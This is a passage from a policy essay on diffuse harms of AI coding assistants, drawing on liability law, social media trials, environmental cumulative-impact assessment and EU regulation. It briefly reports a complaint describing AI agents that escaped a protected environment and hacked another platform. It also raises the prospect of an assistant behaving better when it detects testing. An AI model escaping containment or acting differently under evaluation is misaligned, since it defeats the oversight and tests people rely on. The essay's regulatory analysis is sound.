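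| Users (the engineers) | A little, but mostly with an excuse | No, they only share a way of working | Newcomers' interest in training, and collective ability if they have a union |
| Regulator | Only if it had reason to ask for the research | Probably not, unless it promoted the product | Power to demand evidence, and ability to coordinate firms |

On Young's account, the regulator and the newcomers have a responsibility to act even if neither is to blame. Her account is also the least precise, because the four grounds can conflict and she offers no formula for weighing them. The newcomers, for example, have the strongest interest in change but the least power to bring it about.

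The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to Young's book, that responsibility which only looks forward lets past wrongdoers escape blame. If the developer ought to turn the feature on this year and doesn't, Nussbaum thinks we should blame it next year for that failure. Otherwise it could neglect its responsibility every year and only ever be told what it should do next.

She is right that people must eventually be held responsible. But Young never proposed abandoning the liability model, which can apply once somebody has neglected a definite task. Suppose the developer sees the test results in January and agrees to change the default by June. If it has done nothing by July, an identifiable party has failed to do a particular thing by a particular date, and blaming it needs no new theory. Young's worry that blame makes people defensive is still a good reason to begin with the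 agreement. This reply works less well for an engineer who never got round to joining a campaign for better training, since nobody can say exactly what she failed to do.

Blame can also fall on the most visible people. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that companies and public debate shift responsibility for structural harms onto users. One of their examples is the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. To follow this advice, the newcomers would need the skill they are losing. Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibilities, and that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. They also cite research on climate debates to argue that attention to personal choices tends to crowd out attention to policy.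 The same may be true of AI, but it would need its own evidence.

### But-for causation

Courts mostly use the liability model. A person suing for negligence usually has to show that she was injured, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The ordinary test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have been unhurt, the test correctly treats the driver's conduct as a cause of the injury.

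The but-for test gives a strange result when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose the shorter deadlines alone would have caused the newcomers' six-point loss, and so would the assistant alone. The firm can correctly say that the loss would have happened without its deadlines, and the developer can correctly say the same about the assistant. Courts have long made exceptions for such cases, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. For most purposes this standard still includes the but-for test, so a defendant whose conduct made no difference is usually not held liable.

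No single answer from the assistant would pass either test. Suing over the whole product avoids that problem, but the claimant then has to prove that the product harmed her in particular. Of the million engineers whose scores fell by 0.2 standard deviations, about 36,000 can't work safely without AI, 13,000 more than if they had never used the assistant. Civil courts decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If nothing else distinguishes the 36,000, there is a 36% chance (13/36) that the assistant made the difference for any one of them. All 36,000 would therefore lose, even if everyone agreed that the assistant had harmed 13,000 of them.

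A court could instead award each of them 36% of her loss. The developer would then pay the right total, but 23,000 people would get money for something it hadn't done to them and the other 13,000 would get too little. Courts have mostly refused to do this, except in some medical cases where a doctor's mistake cost a patient a chance of recovery. If the assistant had more than doubled the number who couldn't work safely, the chance would have been above 50% and all of them could have won in full. A modest change in the size of the effect can therefore determine whether proof based on averages is useless or sufficient.

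### Why people seldom sue

Few claims over a diffuse harm would reach the question of causation. Smuha describes three problems that stop people from bringing such claims: the knowledge gap problem, the threshold problem and the egocentrism problem.

People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, or can't prove it because they don't know how the system works. The law blog Inside Class Actions describes a privacy suit over Google's Gemini in which the plaintiffs listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" accessed. The court found no concrete injury because they hadn't identified any data that Gemini had accessed or used. It is reasonable to expect plaintiffs to show that something happened to them, but the company is much better placed than its users to know what its system accessed, so some people with a real injury would lose for the same reason.

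The first obstacle is that a harm may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. If an assistant costs each of ten million people $20, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire an expert witness to recover $20. American class actions were designed for this situation and let one case cover everyone with the same complaint. They work well when a bank overcharges every customer by the same amount, but they would work badly for engineers, some of whom have lost a skill while others have gained one, because a court would have to examine each engineer individually.

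Smuha uses the term "egocentrism problem" for cases where a person agrees to a practice for her own benefit and so gives up a claim that would also have protected others. Smuha's main example is data protection, where one person's consent to share data can help a company target somebody who never consented. Similarly, a senior engineer may happily accept an AI assistant that saves her from answering a newcomer's questions, but the newcomer had no say in that choice.

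Courts have occasionally overcome these obstacles. Smuha mentions the Urgenda case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the government had to cut greenhouse gas emissions to protect its citizens' human rights. The government had argued that Dutch emissions were too small a part of the problem to matter, and the court replied that every country was responsible for its share. That reasoning would also rebut a developer's argument that its assistant was only one influence among many. But the defendant in Urgenda was a state with treaty obligations, and the science connecting emissions to harm was already strong. Smuha adds that such cases typically still require proof of individual harm.

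### Market share and increased risk

When many companies have contributed to a serious harm, judges have sometimes relaxed the rules of causation so that victims don't go without a remedy. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell said she had cancer because her mother, while pregnant with her, had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't find out whose pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue makers that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would pay its share of the damages unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

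Suppose 1,000 women each have an injury worth $1 million, and four companies made the drug.

| Company | Market share | Women it probably injured | Pays to each woman | Pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | $500,000 | $500 million |
| B | 30% | 300 | $300,000 | $300 million |
| C | 10% | 100 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| D (bankrupt) | 10% | 100 | Nothing | Nothing |

Company B pays $300 million, about what it would have paid if every woman had kept the bottle. It pays some women it never harmed and underpays those it did, but over many cases its total payments match the damage it caused. Each woman receives $900,000 because the California court later confirmed that the other companies don't have to make up a missing share.

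The rule helps plaintiffs who can't identify whose product harmed them. The engineer doesn't have that problem, because her records show which assistant she used and what it told her. But she can't show that she would have kept her skill without it, and market shares wouldn't help her show it. The rule also depends on the products being interchangeable. Every company's DES was equally dangerous, but two assistants with equal market shares may differ greatly in how much practice they leave to their users.

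Market-share liability might better fit the damage that convincing fakes do to trust in genuine recordings. A villager whose real video of soldiers nobody believed could not say which company's video generator had made people so suspicious. A court could in principle divide the damages among the generators' developers, but market share would be a poor measure of their contributions because they differ in how many deceptive videos their products make and how well they label them. And most people who have become less sure of what they see have no disbelieved video to bring to court.

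British judges relaxed the causation requirement in a different way in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Medical science could not establish which exposure was responsible. Suppose a man worked ten years for one employer, six for a second and four for a third, with the same asbestos exposure each year. No single employer is more likely than not to have caused his cancer, so he would get nothing under the but-for test, even though negligence by at least one of them certainly caused it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could recover from any employer that had materially increased his risk.

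This looks more promising for the engineer, because she would need to show only that her assistant had raised the risk of losing her skill. But the judges kept the exception narrow. Mesothelioma is an unmistakable disease that rarely has a cause other than asbestos, whereas an engineer's score can fall because she is tired, has changed jobs or dislikes debugging. The employers had also been negligent, and a developer that supplied seven thousand good answers could reasonably argue that it had not. The developer that left a protective feature off would find that harder to argue.

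Another asbestos case shows that a claim can fail, even against a negligent employer, if the harm doesn't count as an injury. In *Johnston v NEI International Combustion* (2007), the claimants had pleural plaques, small scars on the lining of the lungs caused by asbestos. The plaques had no symptoms, but they showed that the men had breathed in enough asbestos to be at risk of serious disease, and some of the men were very anxious. The House of Lords held that they had no claim, because neither the harmless scars nor the risk nor the anxiety counted as an injury, even in combination. A newcomer who scores 64 instead of 70, and whose work is still good because she has the assistant, has less to show a court than these men, who had negligent employers, a known cause and scars visible on a scan.

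### The social media trials

Recent trials over social media have made more progress, because the plaintiffs found a way to sue over years of use without objecting to any specific content. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the first of these to reach a verdict in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube as the defendants.

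Section 230, a federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They argued that these features led people to use the platforms for longer and less deliberately. In March 2026, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

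Suing over design solves part of the problem of many small causes, because a plaintiff can trace thousands of unobjectionable videos to one decision that the company had reasons for and kept records of. The same approach could work against the developer of an AI assistant. A plaintiff might object to the follow-up questions that Maitra and colleagues say chatbots add to keep people engaged, or to a default that supplies an answer before the user has tried. Section 230 may also protect AI developers less, because their own models write the replies.

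Kaley still had to prove an injury, and she had one that a jury could recognise. The verdict is about her case and doesn't show that social media harms young people on average. It is compatible with Orben and Przybylski's finding that technology use explains very little of the variation in adolescents' well-being, since a product can harm a few people while making little difference to most.

The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and by mid-July both had filed notices of appeal but not yet their arguments. Throughout the trial, they complained that the evidence included content protected by Section 230, so the appeal may test whether design can be separated from content. Autoplay, for example, is a design feature, but it probably wouldn't be addictive if the videos were always dull. Thousands of similar lawsuits could depend on the answer.

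Other cases have ended without a court deciding that question. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed the Los Angeles result and a "historic verdict" in New Mexico the day before. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

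The largest sum came from a case that state governments brought. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, as News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports. It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. Governments can often seek penalties for a company's conduct without proving that it harmed each child, and they can afford a long case, so they face fewer of the obstacles Smuha describes than individuals do.

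States have begun to use similar arguments against AI developers. Eight sued OpenAI in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those against Meta. The central allegation is that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, which concerns individual replies that any reader could object to. Florida's suit, filed in June, makes similar allegations but also claims that ChatGPT addicts young users, which is closer to a diffuse harm.

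### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is a harm to something the public shares, such as its health, and is probably the closest traditional law comes to Smuha's idea of societal harm.

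Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) matters for diffuse harms because it tests who may go to court on behalf of the public. The harms it describes are mostly not diffuse. It begins with hundreds of AI agents that escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, which is an identifiable injury with a known date and victim. It goes on to cyberattacks, biological weapons and the possible death of everyone on Earth.

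Until 2004, anyone could sue under this Californian law on behalf of the general public, even if the practice had not harmed them. Diffuse harms need this kind of claim. But critics complained that lawyers were using the law to file frivolous suits against small businesses without having an injured client, and voters restricted it. Private plaintiffs now have standing, the right to bring a case, only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. Nobody has yet lost money because of the risk that AI might one day destroy humanity, and a company whose platform was hacked by an AI agent would have to bring its own case.

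The nonprofits answer that they have lost resources of their own, which they diverted from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A good precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). The association sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside Aetna's network. It said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, for example by advising doctors and writing to regulators. Justice Evans held for a unanimous state Supreme Court that time diverted in this way can count as lost money or property.

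Under the ruling, the organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the organisation's costs must be separate from those of the lawsuit. Injuries to its members don't count, but even a very small loss of its own is enough. Each nonprofit will have to show what it spent, what it would otherwise have done, and that it was responding to the companies' conduct rather than preparing to sue. This could be difficult for a group that normally campaigns about AI, because the companies can argue that it was only doing its usual work. A lower court accepted a similar argument from Aetna, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

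The companies may also cite a 2024 US Supreme Court decision, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that an organisation can't create standing just by spending money to oppose something. California's courts don't have to follow that decision when they interpret a state law, but the voters who restricted the law in 2004 borrowed the term "injury in fact" from federal cases. A San Francisco judge has to follow the California Supreme Court's 2023 ruling unless that court overrules it.

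If the nonprofits have standing, they still have to persuade the judge that developing these models is unlawful or unfair and that a court should halt it. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, only the return of their money or an order to stop the practice. For a diffuse harm, that limit could be an advantage, because nobody would have to calculate what each victim had lost.

An association of engineers that has run training courses for years might spend 200 hours on a new one for members who can no longer find faults without AI. It couldn't sue over its members' lost skills, but under the 2023 ruling it might be able to sue over its own 200 hours and ask the court to order the assistant's developer to turn on the feature that protects newcomers. It would then have to prove that leaving the feature off was unfair. Its best evidence would be the test scores of 64 and 70, which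 it would have only if the firm had run the test and agreed to hand over the results.

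## What regulators can require

A law can require a firm to test its engineers and give the regulator the results. Since the 1970s, environmental law has required studies of this kind before anyone has proved harm. It has also long dealt with minor actions that add up to serious harm, such as draining one small wetland after another.

### Cumulative impact assessment

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued rules requiring agencies to include cumulative impacts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) defines these as the impacts that result when a project's effects are added to those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. They can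 come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for federal agencies, divides the assessment into eleven steps. One of its examples is a proposed power plant upstream of a trout spawning ground. The table applies the steps to the trout and to a hypothetical review of AI coding assistants.

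| Step | Trout | New engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the effects that matter | Fewer trout | Weaker fault-finding without AI |
| 2. Set the area | The river as far as the spawning ground | All software firms in the country |
| 3. Set the period | The life of the plant | Five years |
| 4. List other activities with an effect | An existing mine and planned logging | Rival assistants, shorter deadlines, less mentoring |
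| 5. Estimate the capacity to withstand stress | How many lost fish the population can replace | How little practice newcomers can manage with |
| 6. Describe the stresses and any legal limits | Sediment and warm water | Answers that replace practice |
| 7. Define a baseline | Trout numbers before the mine | Scores before firms had assistants |
| 8. Trace causes and effects | How sediment kills eggs | Whether ready answers prevent learning |
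| 9. Judge the size and significance of the total | Whether the trout can survive all three projects | Whether newcomers can still supervise AI |
| 10. Look for ways to reduce it | Cool the water before releasing it | Ask what newcomers have tried before answering |
| 11. Monitor and adapt | Count the trout every year | Test newcomers every year |

The fourth step matters most for diffuse harm, because it stops each contributor from studying only its own small share. Assessors can still leave some sources out. In the trout example, they can ignore a nearby farm because its sediment enters the river below the spawning ground. In the ninth step, assessors can't just add up the effects, because some partly cancel each other and others make each other worse. For instance, nutrients and warm water can together cause a bloom of algae that removes more oxygen from a river than the two would separately.

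Agencies often analyzed cumulative effects badly. The handbook cites a review of 89 of the shorter environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions, and just three discussed the effects on every affected resource. Agencies were writing about 45,000 of these assessments a year, compared with 450 full ones, so most decisions probably received little cumulative analysis.

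Other countries have had similar trouble. Duinker and Greig describe cumulative effects assessment in Canada as "in dire straits", partly because it is tied to individual projects and aims to get them approved. In New Zealand, according to *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment*, practice has fallen short because it lacks strong guidance and court decisions have confused the subject. If a law only told AI developers to "consider cumulative effects", each would probably write just a paragraph about them.

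### The American repeal

The first Trump administration repealed the 1978 definition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), and the Biden administration restored it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council to issue binding rules. The Council withdrew all of those rules in February and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*).

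The 1969 Act is still in force, so agencies must still study environmental effects. But some commenters on the withdrawal objected that the Council told agencies in its new guidance not to consider cumulative effects. California still reviews projects under its own law, and its transport department has kept its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online for those reviews.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) says the Council removed the regulations because it has no power to bind other agencies without the 1977 order. It also cites a May 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court complained that a "modest procedural requirement" had grown into an obstacle that paralysed agencies. Agencies afraid of lawsuits had been writing ever longer studies and taking ever more time over them. Neither the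 Council's lack of power nor these delays suggest that small effects don't add up.

Delay is still a good reason not to copy the American system for AI. If a developer had to finish a three-year study before each release, its model would be obsolete by the time anyone could use it. Regulators could instead require monitoring after release, though some harm would then happen before anyone measured it. That seems acceptable if the harm is slow and people can recover from it, but less so if an office loses everybody who could teach the lost skill.

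The Act is also limited in that it requires agencies to consider effects but not to reach any particular decision, a point the Council stresses. An agency could find that a power plant would wipe out the trout, publish the finding and approve the plant.

### The sliding baseline

Suppose a river has 1,000 trout and the authorities approve any project that would kill less than 10% of the trout living there at the time. If each project kills 5%, they all pass. After ten projects the river has 599 trout, and after twenty it has 358.

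*Quantifying Process-Based Mitigation Strategies in Historical Context*, a study of how rivers change course, calls this a "sliding baseline" and attributes it to the American practice of comparing projects with current conditions. It is an official version of the shifting baselines that Pauly noticed among fisheries scientists. The handbook's chapter *Describing the Affected Environment* advised agencies to include past cumulative effects in the baseline where feasible, but records of past conditions are often too scarce to do this.

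Tyack, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, think assessments should start from the threatened population rather than from a single new project. After centuries of fishing, pollution and building, the company behind one project can hardly work out how its effects combine with all the others. They would instead measure the population's health and ask which combination of stresses to reduce to bring the risk to an acceptable level. They admit that neither the theory nor the data are ready, and that their approach needs far more monitoring than anyone now pays for.

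AI assistants could produce a sliding baseline quickly, because developers release new versions several times a year and usually compare each one with its predecessor. If each version lowers newcomers' scores on a fault-finding test by one point and the limit is two points per version, six versions could lower their scores from 70 to 64 without any version exceeding the limit. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep the original 70 as the standard and begin by measuring how newcomers perform, rather than by evaluating any one product.

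### Smuha's three borrowings

Smuha proposes that European lawmakers borrow three things from environmental law: public oversight, public monitoring, and procedural rights that don't depend on proving individual harm.

Under public oversight, authorities would check whether developers and users of AI meet set standards, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on victims suing. Organisations would also have to assess in advance how a system might affect interests such as democracy and the rule of law, and publish the assessment. For example, a welfare office that wanted to use AI to select claims for investigation would publish its assessment for public comment before buying the system.

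Smuha models public monitoring on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes independent information about the state of the environment. An equivalent for AI would track long-term effects that no individual company has a reason to measure. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that existing indexes break it down into more concrete parts. Researchers could do the same for independent judgement by measuring how many faults engineers find unaided and how often they notice that an assistant is wrong.

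Companies might then try to improve the indicator without improving what it stands for. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A developer that knew which faults were in the fault-finding test could have its assistant drill newcomers on them. The monitoring agency would therefore have to keep its questions secret, replace some of them every year, and check the scores against something harder to fake, such as the number of faults that reach customers.

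The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions. It lets people request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on proposed decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. Smuha wants similar rights over AI that public authorities use, and suggests exploring whether they could extend to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media platforms.

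A right of this kind would remove the obstacle facing the nonprofits suing in San Francisco, because they wouldn't need to show a loss of their own. It would also give the court an easier question, since judges can tell whether a welfare office published an assessment much more readily than whether its software weakened the rule of law. But American critics blamed lawsuits over missing or incomplete studies for years of delay. The right to information carries much less of this risk, and it would by itself help the engineers' association that needs the firm's test scores.

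Smuha applied these ideas to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft assessed the risk of each system in isolation, ignoring the cumulative effects of widespread use, and its ban on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm to individuals. It also gave citizens no right to complain to the authorities. The final Act addresses some of her criticisms by extending the ban to significant harm to groups and letting anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain.

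### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study how these services affect society. Under Article 34, the companies must assess systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects on society, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Article 40 gives researchers access to data.

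ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess risks that include harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Many conversations involve no search. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function. If that argument fails, the assessment may not cover conversations without a web search, such as one in which an engineer asks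 why a test fails.

Enforcement so far suggests that the law can deal with design as well as content. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that let users earn points toward rewards through activities such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment beforehand, and it was concerned that the rewards could be addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The Commission did not have to identify an objectionable video or an injured user. But this was an easy case, since the scheme was new and TikTok could drop it without changing its main product. The outcome also doesn't show that the rewards would have harmed anyone.

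In February 2026 the Commission went further, taking the preliminary view that TikTok's main app breaks the law through features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. These signs are patterns of use over time, which a review of individual videos would not reveal.

The companies' own assessments have been less useful. When the first ones appeared in late 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and other civil society groups criticised them for focusing more on harmful content than on design, and for giving too few figures for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked. A company that writes its own assessment also chooses the baseline, and has little reason to choose an unfavourable one.

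Independent researchers could correct this if they had the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, a question that Pew's click counts couldn't settle. But companies don't always give researchers the access the law requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

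Chatbots raise a harder problem because hardly any of their conversations are public. Approved researchers can request private data, but to study a year of use they would need to link one person's conversations over many months, including those about her health and her marriage. Requiring this access could easily cause direct, traceable harm if the records leaked. For many questions, researchers don't need the text of the conversations. With a user's consent, software on her own computer could count how many questions she asks and how often she requests a full answer, and send only the totals. People who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, but that is a smaller problem than a database of everyone's private conversations.

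### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act regulates models as well as services. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues quote in full, could include diffuse harm. It covers foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, and according to an accompanying recital, such risks grow with a model's reach. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A developer could argue that engineers' loss of practice doesn't meet this condition, because it happens with any assistant that answers their questions well,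 including much weaker ones. Most of the recital's examples are also more sudden, such as major accidents, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to diffuse harm, but the code describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't fit an assistant that is slightly overconfident with everybody but has no strategy.

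Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes. The code lists compounding effects among the features that can make a risk systemic. A developer could therefore study weaker judgement under the code, but could also easily leave it out. On a plain reading, the two laws cover the harms in this table to very different degrees.

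| Possible diffuse harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Users become emotionally dependent | Yes, as a risk to mental well-being | Probably, as a risk to public mental health |
| People stop believing genuine recordings | Probably, as a risk to public debate and elections | Probably, as a risk to democratic processes |
| Engineers lose the ability to check code | Unclear, since the law doesn't mention skills | Possibly, as a risk to society as a whole |
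| Accurate reports overwhelm volunteer maintainers | Probably not | Possibly, if it threatens critical software |

The duty to report serious incidents adds little for diffuse harms. The Act defines these incidents as malfunctions or incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a million engineers each lost two points on a fault-finding test, nobody would have anything to report. If one of them then missed a fault that shut down a power grid, the report would be about the shutdown, not the engineers' lower scores. The code also requires developers to make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, and such a deadline makes sense only for harm that happens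 on a particular day.

### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method for assessing AI projects that includes questions about cumulative effects. It grew out of a proposal by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*. In that proposal, a project team first answers questions about the system and its setting, and the answers are used to generate a report on where the risks lie. The team then consults the people the system could affect and works with them to judge how severe each impact would be, plan how to reduce it and decide when to reassess. Finally, the team compiles evidence that it has done what it promised. In November 2024, the Council's committee on AI adopted a revised version of the method, which governments can use voluntarily.

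Consulting people early is a strength of the method, since newcomers and senior engineers may know that mentoring has stopped before any test reveals it. But the method starts from one project, which is the weakness Duinker and Greig found in Canada. A team that builds an assistant for one firm can ask its engineers what they fear, but can't see how many other assistants those engineers use or what rival firms have done to their training. Only a body that looks across the whole industry could properly answer the question about cumulative effects.

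### A regime for one assistant

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding assistant that tens of millions of people will use, and a regulator wants to know whether using it leaves new engineers less able to work without it. The regulator appoints an independent panel of researchers, paid for by a levy on large developers. The developers have no say in the panel's questions and see the results at the same time as everyone else.

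Before release, the panel names the three outcomes it will measure: how many faults engineers find without AI after two years of work, how many planted errors they notice in an assistant's answers, and how much sound work they finish with the assistant. The third is included to count the benefits. Limiting the list to three reduces the risk of false alarms and keeps the study from growing into the kind of document that American agencies came to dread.

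The panel also tests engineers who have already worked for two years. They average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and this baseline stays fixed for all later versions. Many of these engineers have used other assistants, so the baseline doesn't show how engineers performed before AI, but keeping it fixed prevents the standard from falling further.

To create a comparison group, the panel randomly assigns half the offices to a setting in which the assistant answers newcomers directly, and the other half to one in which it first asks what they have tried. Every office gets the assistant on the first day, so no firm goes without a useful tool and the developer can release it on schedule. With 20 newcomers in each office and 5% of the variation in scores occurring between offices, the panel needs about 153 offices, or 3,060 people, per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point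 difference. If each test costs $150 per person, testing everyone at the start and after two years costs about $1.8 million. This is a small sum for a developer with tens of millions of users but could ruin a new company, so the duty should apply only above a certain number of users.

After two years, these are the results.

| | Direct answers | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found without AI (baseline 70) | 69 | 72 |
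| Deliberate errors noticed | 55% | 63% |
| Sound work finished, compared with before release | 20% more | 17% more |

Engineers who got direct answers have fallen only one point below the baseline, which could have many causes. The comparison between the groups shows that a different setting would have left them three points better off, which is the kind of avoidable gap Galtung had in mind. The panel needs both figures because, if the assistant did equal damage in both settings, the groups would not differ and only the fixed baseline would reveal a fall.

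The regulator has set the trigger at two points, because a loss of that size would leave about 13,000 more engineers per million unable to work safely without AI. To avoid acting on a chance result, it requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above two points. The interval here runs from 2.3 to 3.7, so the result crosses the trigger. Under this rule, a trial of this size would cross the trigger about 80% of the time if the true loss were three points, and about 2.5% of the time if it were exactly two. A regulator more worried about missing a harm than about a false alarm could act whenever the estimate alone exceeds two points.

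Once a result crosses the trigger, the developer has six months to make asking first the default for newcomers, or to adopt another remedy the panel finds equally effective. Users can still switch the default off. Without this duty, the regime would share the weakness of the American law, under which an agency can describe a harm in detail and then do nothing about it.

Newcomers who are asked first, as the remedy requires, finish slightly less work. Losing three percentage points of output to keep three points of skill seems worthwhile if these engineers will spend their careers supervising AI, but wasteful if AI no longer needs their supervision in five years. If asking first had eliminated the whole 20% gain, the duty would have removed most of the assistant's value. The regulator should therefore be able to suspend the duty, provided it publishes its reasons.

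Competition complicates the remedy more than the measurement. If only one developer has to ask first, impatient newcomers may switch to a rival that doesn't, and lose the skill anyway. The regulator could apply the same default to every large assistant, and exempt any developer that shows in a similar trial that its product doesn't cause this loss. This would also protect a developer that wanted to ask first but feared losing customers. Developers may be unable to prevent some of the harm. If scores fall in both groups because senior engineers have stopped mentoring, the regulator should place the duty on employers, for example by requiring them to set aside paid hours for mentoring.

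The panel also shouldn't tell the developer which offices are taking the tests, or the assistant could behave more carefully in those offices, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. The developer has to know which setting each office has, so the panel would assign settings in many more offices than it tests to avoid revealing which ones are tested. If two successive groups of newcomers show no meaningful gap and no fall from the baseline, the panel should stop the tests and spend the money on measuring something else.
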